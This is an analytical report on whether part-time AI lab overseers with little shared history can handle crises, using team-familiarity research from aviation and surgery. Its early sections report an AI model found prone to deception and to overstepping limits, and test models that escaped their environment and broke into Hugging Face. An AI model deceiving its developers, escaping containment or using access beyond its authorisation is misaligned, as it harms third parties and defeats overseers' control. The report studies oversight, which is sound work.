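# Can part-time oversight bodies of near-strangers act competently in an AI lab crisis?

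## What a crisis at an AI lab asks of its overseers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models. The people who can question or stop such a company in an emergency include part-time directors, trustees and committee members, some of whom have worked together for only months. Whether such a group can act competently is disputed, because research on teams is mixed. Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, studied 1,004 projects at Wipro, an Indian software firm, and found that a 50% increase in team members' experience of working together was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. They also caution that most such research concerns fairly routine work, such as surgery, auditing and flying, that the benefit may not extend to more inventive work, and that teams kept together too long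 may grow stale. Because an emergency at an AI developer is far from routine, one reader of this evidence can expect near-strangers to falter, while another can expect clear roles to make up for their unfamiliarity. Others worry that closeness makes overseers less independent, or think that the outcome depends on power and information, however well the overseers know each other.

In this report, an *oversight body* is a board, trust, committee or response group that can question, delay or stop what an AI developer does, or that must respond when something goes wrong. A *lab crisis* is an event at a frontier AI developer that forces a high-stakes decision within hours or days on incomplete information. *Near-strangers* are members who have worked together in few or no meetings, decisions or exercises, however experienced each of them is.

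### Three kinds of lab crisis

**A dangerous finding about a model.** On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

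After a finding like this, someone has to decide whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it or abandon it. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026) describes who decides at OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question.

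Before release, the developer sets the schedule, so overseers may have days or even weeks to decide, and the harm from delay is mostly commercial. A finding after release is harder to handle because customers already depend on the model, anyone who might misuse it can do so while it remains available, and withdrawing it also causes harm. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving Astra but argues that a private company should not make that decision, an objection that would apply even if every decision were right.

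**A crisis may be a security breach or a model acting outside its authorised limits.** In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing. The models then gained wider privileges and moved through the platform's internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The attack moved far faster than any committee could. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

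Engineers have to contain an event like this within minutes or hours, and no part-time body can do it for them. Overseers can help decide what happens next, including whether to suspend similar tests, whom to tell, and on what conditions testing may resume. Telling the victim is the most urgent. Yet Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed to the platform that it was responsible only about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's review had external advisers and oversight from the Safety and Security Committee.

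**When trust in the leadership breaks down**, the board itself must decide whether the chief executive stays. OpenAI's board made that decision in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. He returned four days later. The board must also decide who runs the company in the meantime and what to tell staff, investors and regulators. If the board is divided or at fault, the decision can pass to whoever appoints the directors. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and that OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

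Directors can often choose when to act, but once they announce a dismissal, employees and investors respond within hours. The board therefore has to do most of its thinking beforehand, in secret. It also loses its usual source of information, because the managers who brief it are parties to the dispute.

### The legal deadlines

Two American states set deadlines for reporting the most serious events to government. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are similar, and both set a shorter deadline for emergencies that threaten life. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

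| | New York, RAISE Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | From 1 January 2027 | Already in force |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | The developer discovers the incident |
| Who receives the report | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The Office of Emergency Services |
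| Deadline where there is imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same narrow way. Theft of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

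Much of what would count as a lab crisis falls outside this definition. Astra's deceptiveness came to light in OpenAI's own tests, so it probably would not qualify. Dismissing a chief executive plainly would not qualify either. The Hugging Face breach is a closer case, and would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI itself as well as attacking someone else. If the breach had qualified, and OpenAI had known from the start what its models were doing, a ten-day silence would have met California's deadline and missed New York's by a week.

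The reporting clauses also bind only the developer, and neither sets a deadline for telling a board or a safety committee. In New York, a committee that wants a say in whether an event is reportable has at most three days, including weekends. Because the clause uses the words "reasonable belief", those days may start before anyone at the company has reached a firm conclusion. Both states let a developer amend its first report, which makes it easier to file early on partial evidence. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

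### Four tests of competence

A competent oversight body learns of the problem in time, reaches a reasoned decision in time, has the authority to make that decision, and can get the company to follow it. It needs all four because a wise decision protects nobody if it comes after the release or the company ignores it.

Overseers need to learn of a problem while there is still something to decide, and this can fail well below the level of the board. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI missed several signs, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A committee that relies on staff for its information will not hear of a danger that the staff have failed to recognise. The number of incidents makes this worse. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic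 in the FTC's crosshairs*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents by late September 2026. Whoever picks out the few that overseers need to see has a great deal of influence over what the overseers can do.

A decision is reasoned if the people making it have heard the best available evidence, including from those who know most and those who disagree, have compared the main alternatives, and can explain their choice. The outcome is a poor guide to whether they met this standard, since a committee that holds back a model that later turns out to be harmless may still have decided well given what it knew.

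Overseers need authority over the specific decision a crisis requires. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to halt a release, which Stokel-Walker traces to a memorandum between the company and California's attorney general. Replacing directors is also a real power, but it is a slow and indirect way to stop a model that is already causing harm.

For a decision to hold, the company must carry it out and it must survive the reaction. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but their decision lasted four days. A technical order can fail less visibly, for instance if a team pauses one test but continues a similar one under another name. Outsiders can rarely check whether such an order was followed. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose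 so little.

Knowing one another should help members most in reaching a reasoned decision in time. It might also help them learn of problems early, if they share worries informally, and hold firm under pressure, if they trust one another. It cannot give them authority, which comes from charters, contracts and law.

### Measuring team familiarity

*Team familiarity* is how much the members of a group have worked with one another before. The usual measure is an average over pairs. Staats (2012), in *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, counts the projects that each pair of team members has shared over the past three years, adds up the counts and divides by the number of possible pairs. For a team of *n* people:

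team familiarity = (sum of past shared tasks over all pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

An invented safety committee has five members who have all attended the same 12 monthly meetings. Five people make 10 pairs, and each pair has shared 12 meetings, so the total is 120 and the score is 120 / 10 = 12. Two members then leave and two newcomers replace them. Only the three pairs among the members who stayed have any history together, so the total drops to 3 × 12 = 36 and the score to 36 / 10 = 3.6. Replacing 40% of the members has removed 70% of the familiarity, because each departure ends that member's ties with everyone else on the committee. One replacement would have left six of the original pairs and a score of 7.2, while three would have left one pair and a score of 1.2.

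Recovery depends on how often the committee meets. Every meeting that all five attend adds one to every pair, so with monthly meetings the score passes 12 again at the ninth. A committee that meets quarterly needs another three years to return to its earlier score, because its 12 meetings fill the whole three-year window and old meetings drop out of the count as new ones enter.

The plain average gives the hundredth shared task the same weight as the second. *What Drives Team Success?* (2025), a study of players in competitive team matches, uses the logarithm of the average instead, so each further match adds less. That assumption seems sensible for committees too, where going from no shared meetings to three probably matters more than going from 30 to 33.

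Familiarity scores from different settings are hard to compare because some count projects and others count meetings. The median project in Staats's sample of 638 lasted six months, and the average pair had shared only 0.4 projects. Our invented committee scores 12 because it has met 12 times, but at two hours a meeting that is only 24 hours in total. Measured by time spent working together, its members may know one another less well than two engineers who have shared one project.

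Counting shared projects also doesn't measure how people worked together. Staats separated projects that pairs had worked on at the same site from those they had worked on at different sites. An increase of one standard deviation in same-site history was associated with 27% fewer expected defects, while history built up at a distance had no detectable benefit. Committees that meet mostly by video may therefore gain less from working together, though writing software is very different from questioning a chief executive. A manager's history with the engineers was also associated with projects that kept closer to budget and schedule, and the engineers' history with one another was associated with fewer defects. Two committees with the same average familiarity could therefore differ considerably if the chair knows everybody on one and is a newcomer to the other.

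Staats deliberately counts shared work and leaves out whether people belong to the same club or knew each other beforehand, so two old friends who have never worked together score zero when they join a board. Work that two members shared at another organisation should count, but it is easily missed when the records come from a single firm, as they did in Staats's study. The score also doesn't measure what members know about the lab. Five people who have attended every meeting together may not know which engineer can shut down a test on a Saturday night, while a newcomer who once ran such tests may know whom to call.

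## Who the overseers are and how long they have served together

The outside overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic work part-time, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere. Most members of OpenAI's safety committee have probably worked together for more than two years, but half of Anthropic's trustees joined in the second half of 2026. At the other large developers and in government, the people closest to a lab crisis are mostly full-time staff, though an emergency may still bring together people who have never worked with one another.

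### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI made this committee independent of its management in September 2024 and gave it four members. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. D'Angelo had already been through one lab crisis as a member of the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

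Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026, the month OpenAI shelved Astra. He is new to the committee but led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so in a crisis at OpenAI he could help the committee but not CAISI.

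The Foundation's announcement names only one of Christiano's new colleagues, Kolter. If the other three members from 2024 are still there, as seems likely, the committee has five members, who form ten pairs. Six of those pairs have served together for about 27 months, and the four that include Christiano have served together for three months at most. The average is about 17 months ((6 × 27 + 4 × 3) / 10). It is unclear how often the committee meets, so this can't be converted into a number of shared meetings.

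Besides halting a release, the committee can require changes to safety procedures, and its authority covers the commercial company as well as the non-profit. Kolter sits only on the non-profit's board. Stokel-Walker presents this as a response to the worry that the prospect of profit might sway the many non-profit directors who also sit on the company's board. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's. An observer can hear what the company's directors hear, which may help the committee learn of a problem before management formally refers it.

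### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five seats and four trustees. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since 2023 and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined in June 2025. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined on 9 July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed on 21 October.

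Stubbs took one of two empty seats, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The other had opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. It was still empty in November, when the company filed the final prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

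None of the four works for the trust full-time. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation. Stubbs remains on Harvard's faculty and on a faculty committee on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

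Turnover has been high. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Christiano, another of the five, is now on OpenAI's committee. When two others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left, Anthropic credited them with helping to build the trust and appoint directors such as Reed Hastings. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. The rules therefore allow a group to stay together for many years or to change almost completely within two years.

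The mix of expertise has changed too. Anthropic describes the trust as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present trustees cover the last three, but none has made a career in AI safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. If a crisis centered on a technical finding, the trustees would depend heavily on others to explain it.

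### How familiar the trustees are

Of the six possible pairs among the four trustees, only Shah and Fontaine served together before July 2026. Judged only by months served together, the trustees look like near-strangers. According to a news aggregator's summary, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that they meet weekly and see Anthropic's leadership as often as every other week. If so, they have built up shared experience much faster than a board that meets once a quarter. The last column of the table gives upper estimates because it assumes weekly meetings since June 2025 with everyone present.

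| Pairs | Together since | Months by 5 December 2026 | Shared meetings per pair, if weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Fontaine | June 2025 | 18 | 78 |
| Bernanke with Shah, and with Fontaine | 9 July 2026 | 5 | 21 |
| Stubbs with each of the other three | 21 October 2026 | 1.5 | 6 |

The familiarity score is (78 + 2 × 21 + 3 × 6) / 6 = 138 / 6 = 23 shared meetings per pair, nearly twice the invented committee's 12. The score drops to about 16 if the trustees met monthly until Bernanke arrived and weekly afterwards, and to about five if they have met monthly throughout. The report dates from when the trust had only three members, and the trustees may have changed their meeting schedule since Stubbs joined.

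The number of shared meetings also varies widely between pairs. Under the weekly assumption, the meetings Shah and Fontaine have shared with each other make up more than half of the total. Bernanke has attended 21 meetings and is hardly a near-stranger any longer, while Stubbs has met with his colleagues six times at most. Filling the fifth seat would add four pairs with no shared meetings and cut the average from 23 to about 14.

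Comparing groups by their members' joining dates can mislead, because the groups may meet at different rates. The average pair on OpenAI's committee has served together for about 17 months, compared with a little over five on Anthropic's trust. But the committee would have to meet about every three weeks to match the trust's 23 shared meetings.

### What the trust can do

The trust's main power is over the four board seats it fills, while the founders' shares carry enough votes to choose the other three directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote.

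Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the charter as it stood before the listing and gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. The requirement would help little in a security breach, which the company wouldn't plan and so couldn't warn about in advance.

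Management normally makes decisions about models. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plan to develop or deploy a model are adequate. The clearest case in which trustees vote on a model themselves is an exception that Sharma (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Both the trust and the board must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

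Outsiders could not study the full terms of Anthropic's trust until 26 October 2026, when the company filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. Four days earlier, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its provisions as undisclosed.

Given these powers, the trustees would probably matter most if trust in the leadership broke down, when the make-up of the board can decide the outcome. They would matter less in the first days after a dangerous finding, unless the company used the relative-risk argument. For the rest of such a crisis, the important question is how well the directors know one another.

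### Anthropic's board and its safety committee

Six people sat on Anthropic's board in late October 2026. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, are also members. The trust elected the other three: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The seventh seat, which the trust also fills, had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

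That vacancy leaves the trust without a majority in practice, because the directors it elected hold only three of the six filled seats. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks tied votes unless he has a conflict of interest. If the three trust-elected directors had wanted to hold back a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie in his own favour. It is unclear whether the charter adopted at the listing keeps this rule.

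The board's safety and risk committee is even smaller. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, lists Narasimhan and Liddell as its only members. Both joined the board in 2026, so they have served together for less than a year. It is unclear how often the committee meets. Sharma describes its role as helping to oversee the safety and security of models, which is much vaguer than the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release.

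A committee of two can convene quickly but has no majority when its members disagree. The full board and the trust also had even numbers of members that autumn, so their votes could have tied too. Part-time members can also be hard to reach. Novartis has its headquarters in Basel, nine hours ahead of San Francisco, so news of an emergency late on a Friday afternoon in California would reach Narasimhan after midnight if he is at home.

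When the trust and the board must both approve a risk report, familiarity between the two bodies matters as much as familiarity within each. Bernanke and Stubbs joined the trust after it had chosen all three of its sitting directors, so neither helped select them. They may have met the directors since, but a familiarity score calculated separately for each body would not show it. The longest working relationship on the board is probably between its two executives, siblings who founded the company together, so overseers on a board like this one can be newer to one another than the managers they oversee.

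The board may become more stable once most of the founders have left and their special voting share is gone. The directors will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will come up for election each year. This would preserve more of the directors' shared history than electing everyone at once.

### The other large developers

At Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the groups closest to a decision about a model consist of employees. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two such groups: an internal review council led by its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, and a council on the safety of advanced AI led by Shane Legg, a co-founder. In safety frameworks published in 2025, Meta left the decision on a risky model to a leadership team, Microsoft left it to executive officers or their delegates, and xAI planned to name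 individual employees as "risk owners". These arrangements may have changed since.

None of those frameworks gave an outside body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust the power to stop a release. The parent companies' directors have general authority over management, but they also oversee advertising, cloud computing and much else. A dangerous finding at one of these companies would therefore go first to colleagues who work in the same organisation every day. These colleagues are less likely to be near-strangers, but they answer to the managers whose plans they review.

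### Incident-response groups

Companies that run large computer systems generally keep a small group of security engineers on call and add other people as an incident develops. These may include lawyers, communications staff, the engineers who built the affected system and outside investigators. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach followed this pattern at least in part, since it included outside advisers. Little is known outside the companies about who belongs to each developer's on-call group or how often its members have handled an emergency together.

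Governments have standing organisations with full-time staff. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both employ technical specialists who test models, largely by agreement with the developers, and neither began as a regulator. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. From August 2026, the Commission can use the EU's AI Act to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

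A permanent organisation may not have a permanent crisis team. Staff who test models every week may know one another well but never have worked with the lawyers, ministers or intelligence officials who would join them in an emergency. It is unclear which officials in each organisation would take a developer's call outside working hours, or whether they have a fixed list of people to bring in.

The EU also has a part-time body whose members are closer to being near-strangers than the staff of any of these offices. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission planned for up to 60 members with renewable two-year terms. On a panel of 60, most members would share little work with most of the others unless they split into smaller groups. The panel cannot stop a model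 itself, so the Commission's full-time officials decide what to do after an alert.

| Body | Members and when they joined | Other work | Main formal power | How often it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman (2024; the last three presumed still serving), Christiano (September 2026) | Part-time; university, company and government posts | Can halt a release | Unclear |
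| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Shah (2023), Fontaine (June 2025), Bernanke (July 2026), Stubbs (October 2026), one vacancy | Part-time; charity, think tank and university posts | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Weekly, as reported in September 2026 |
| Anthropic safety and risk committee | Liddell and Narasimhan (both 2026) | Part-time; Narasimhan runs Novartis | Helps oversee model safety and security | Unclear |
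| Internal groups at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Executives and other employees | Full-time at the company | Review or approve models | Unclear |
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Mostly full-time | Test models, largely by agreement | Standing organisations |
| EU AI Office | European Commission staff | Mostly full-time | Enforces AI Act rules; the Commission can require a model's withdrawal | Standing organisation |
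| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Part-time | Can send a formal alert to the AI Office | Unclear |

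## The view that near-strangers perform badly under pressure

One view is that an oversight body with newcomers, such as Christopher Stubbs on Anthropic's trust and Paul Christiano on OpenAI's safety committee, is weaker in a lab crisis than its members' individual records suggest. Capable people who haven't worked together lose time finding out who can do what, misread one another, and keep quiet when they should object. Pressure makes these problems worse by leaving the group no time to fix them. Support for this view comes from research on flight crews, surgeons, trauma teams and software engineers, who usually do better with people they have worked with before.

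### How working together could help

*Transactive memory* is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what and who is good at what. Argote introduces the idea in *How Strong Transactive Memory in Trauma Units Benefits Patients* with married couples, who come to divide up what each remembers. In a working group, people watch one another deal with problems and learn whose knowledge is reliable on which subject. They then start to specialise, because each can leave some things to the others. When a hard question comes up, the group knows whom to ask and how much weight to give the answer.

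*Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) measures the strength of a transactive memory system by combining the group's stock of knowledge, how much members specialise, how far they agree on who knows what, and how accurate those beliefs are. Accuracy matters because a committee can wrongly agree that its most confident member understands model testing.

A committee of well-known people has some transactive memory from the start. Members know before they first meet that Ben Bernanke understands financial panics or that Christiano understands alignment. But a CV is a poor guide to who exaggerates or who gives way when an executive pushes back, and members mostly learn that by working together.

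Shared experience can also give members the same picture of the task, which researchers call a *shared mental model*. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, a study of trauma teams, defines it as a shared understanding of roles, responsibilities and how the team interacts. When members' pictures differ, the likely results include duplicated or forgotten tasks and delays. Two members of a safety committee might both vote to "pause" a model, one meaning that the company should refuse new customers and the other that it should cut off everyone. Both would think they had agreed, whereas a committee that had been through a pause before would know to ask which kind was meant.

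People who know the task and one another well can also coordinate without talking. A nurse who has worked with a surgeon for years hands over the next instrument before the surgeon asks. Overseers have less use for this skill, since committees work mostly by talking. It could still save them some time. For example, a chair who knows that one member always wants the raw test results could request them from the company before the meeting.

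Shared experience can make people more willing to speak up. A member who thinks the chair is wrong has to guess how the chair will react, unless the two have disagreed before and stayed on good terms. But closeness can also keep members quiet if they become reluctant to embarrass a friend.

Pressure makes some of these things more valuable than others. When time is short, transactive memory and silent coordination gain the most value, because without them the group has to ask around and discuss who should do what. When the stakes are high and the facts incomplete, speaking up gains the most, since the person in charge is more likely to be wrong and the group has fewer chances to notice before harm follows. A shared picture of the task helps only if it fits the emergency, and a group that shares the wrong picture may make mistakes faster than a group that argues. Overseers in a lab crisis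 usually have hours or days, so they probably depend more on transactive memory and speaking up than on silent coordination.

### Crews on their first day together

Airlines constantly pair trained pilots who have never met, so their accident records can help show whether unfamiliar crews perform worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. For 15 of them, the records showed whether the captain and first officer had flown together on an earlier day. In 11 of the 15 (73%), they had not.

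That figure means little without the share of ordinary crews who are on their first day. The NTSB therefore asked four airlines how long a captain and first officer stayed together, on average, during one month of 1993. If the average pairing lasts *n* days, about one day in *n* is a first day. At one major airline, pairings lasted about 15 days, so about 7% of days were first days. At a small passenger airline, they lasted just over three days, and the share was 30%. The NTSB made the same estimate for first flights.

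| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accident crews with known history | 44% (7 of 16) | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | Not available |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | Not available |

Of the 15 accident crews, 11 were on their first day together, compared with about 30% of ordinary crews at the small passenger airline. If that airline was typical, a crew on its first day was about six times as likely to have such an accident, per day of flying, as a crew that had already flown together. If the major airline was typical, it was about 38 times as likely. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even at 30%, the higher of the two airlines' first-day rates, a random set of 15 crews would include 11 or more first-day crews less than once in a thousand tries.

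Missing records are a more serious problem. Investigators did not know the crew's history in 22 of the 37 accidents. If none of those 22 crews was on its first day together, the share of first-day crews drops to 11 of 37, or 30%, which is no higher than at the small passenger airline. Missing records matter less for first flights. Even if all the crews with unknown histories had flown together before, the share on a first flight would be 7 of 37, or 19%, well above the highest share at any of the four airlines.

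Something other than unfamiliarity could also have caused the pattern. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that job, and a new pilot has had less time to fly with anyone. The NTSB could not establish whether they were less experienced than usual, because airlines differed so much. Disrupted schedules might also pair strangers and put them under strain, and 17 of the 31 accident flights with records were late. One custom that the NTSB checked does not seem to explain the result. Captains often take the controls on a first flight with a new colleague, and captains were flying in most of the accidents, but in 7 of the 12 captain-flown accidents where the pilots' history together was known, the two had flown together before.

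A simulator avoids some of these problems because every crew faces the same flight. The NASA study *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) was designed to measure the effects of fatigue. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a simulated trip that began routinely but later involved an unexpected mechanical fault and a heavy workload. Half the crews flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul work. The others had been off duty for at least three days. The crews who came straight from work were more tired, but an expert observer rated their performance significantly better. They also talked to one another more.

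The NTSB later described this as a comparison of crews who had and had not recently flown together, and noted that the familiar crews made fewer serious errors. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the familiar crews came straight from work, so they had also just had three days of practice at flying. With about ten crews in each group, a few unusually good pilots could also have affected the result. Still, fatigue should have hurt the familiar crews, so whatever helped them outweighed it. Given how much they talked, it probably wasn't silent coordination. That makes the result more relevant to a committee, which works by talking.

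If familiarity did help these crews, about three days of it were enough, and much longer acquaintance may add little. *Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) compared 17 US Air Force tanker crews in a simulated mission that included an emergency. Nine were fixed crews, whose members flew together indefinitely, and eight were ordinary crews, which form for a short time and then disband. The fixed crews made more minor errors, 4.4 per mission compared with 2.6. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in observers' ratings of their teamwork, though 17 crews are too few to rule out a difference in major errors in either direction. The researchers suggest that performance may decline when crew members become too familiar.

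The three aviation studies are consistent with a large gain from the first few days of shared work and little or no gain after that. If committees are similar, Stubbs's first few serious discussions with the other trustees would help the group more than another year of shared work between the two longest-serving members.

### Contradicting the person in charge

The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. Seventy of them, spread across 31 of the accidents, were failures by one crew member to catch or challenge another's mistake. In 53 of the 70, the NTSB had named that mistake as a cause of the accident.

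Crews were much worse at challenging bad decisions than procedural slips. The NTSB counted 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist, and recorded 11 as unchallenged. Of 51 tactical errors, such as failing to change course after a warning, it recorded 28 as unchallenged. Captains made 49 of the 51. Most of the unchallenged tactical errors were failures to act, typically a captain continuing a landing he should have abandoned.

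The NTSB gives several reasons why a first officer might stay silent in that situation. It is harder to be sure that a captain's decision is wrong than to be sure that a switch was forgotten. Questioning the decision can look like questioning the captain's authority. And when the mistake is a failure to act, there is no particular moment to object, so the first officer may keep hoping that the captain will correct it.

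Overseers of an AI developer can be in much the same position. When a chief executive has not paused a model, the inaction does not stand out as a mistake. There may be no obvious moment to object, and objecting means questioning the executive's judgment. If shared experience made people readier to object, it would matter most in this situation.

However, the NTSB did not show that unfamiliarity makes crew members less likely to challenge mistakes, because it did not compare how often familiar and unfamiliar crews did so. It also could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed a mistake or had noticed it and said nothing. Many of the crews were new and most of them missed chances to object, but the link between the two is an inference. NASA's finding that better-performing crews talked more supports that inference only indirectly, because talking more isn't the same as disagreeing more.

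### Faster operations, and sometimes safer ones

Surgery has produced far more data. *A Systematic Review of Operative Team Familiarity on Metrics of Efficiency* (Witmer and colleagues, 2022) covers 15 studies and 24,340 operations. More familiar teams operated faster, by about half a standard deviation on average (standardised mean difference -0.51). If operating times follow a bell curve, a typical operation by a more familiar team would be quicker than about 70% of operations by less familiar teams.

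The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.00, a very large saving, to -0.02, almost none. Each of the 15 studies also looked at only one specialty or procedure. Witmer and colleagues found much more mixed results for patients' health and conclude only that familiarity "may be associated" with benefits other than efficiency.

Two studies of heart surgery differ on whether team familiarity is linked to deaths and complications. *The impact of team familiarity* found that high familiarity was linked to less time on the heart-lung machine, by 24 minutes for medium-risk patients and 27 for high-risk ones, compared with an overall median of 132 minutes. It found no statistically significant link to deaths or major complications. *Evaluating the impact of operative team familiarity*, which followed American patients insured by Medicare, found that the odds of death or complications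 within 30 days were about 11% lower when the surgeon and anaesthetist had worked together more. For aortic valve replacement, the odds of death within 30 days were 28% lower.

The two results may both be consistent with a modest benefit to patients. Only about 700 patients in the first study had major complications, so a reduction of about a tenth would be easy to miss. The benefit may also depend on the setting. Parker, Lei and colleagues found in *The Impact of Surgical Team Familiarity on Length of Procedure* that the links between familiarity and the length of operations and hospital stays were inconsistent across procedures, team members and hospitals.

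The different result for medium- and high-risk patients is some evidence that familiarity helps more when the work is harder, though long and difficult operations also have more minutes to save, which weakens that evidence. A high-risk heart operation is also a known procedure on a patient whose risks the team has already assessed, whereas a lab crisis could be difficult because nobody has yet worked out what the problem is.

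### Shared experience or simply more experience

People who have worked together a great deal usually also have more individual experience, so a familiar team may do well only because its members are experienced. To separate the two effects, researchers have to control for each member's own experience and see whether shared experience still matters.

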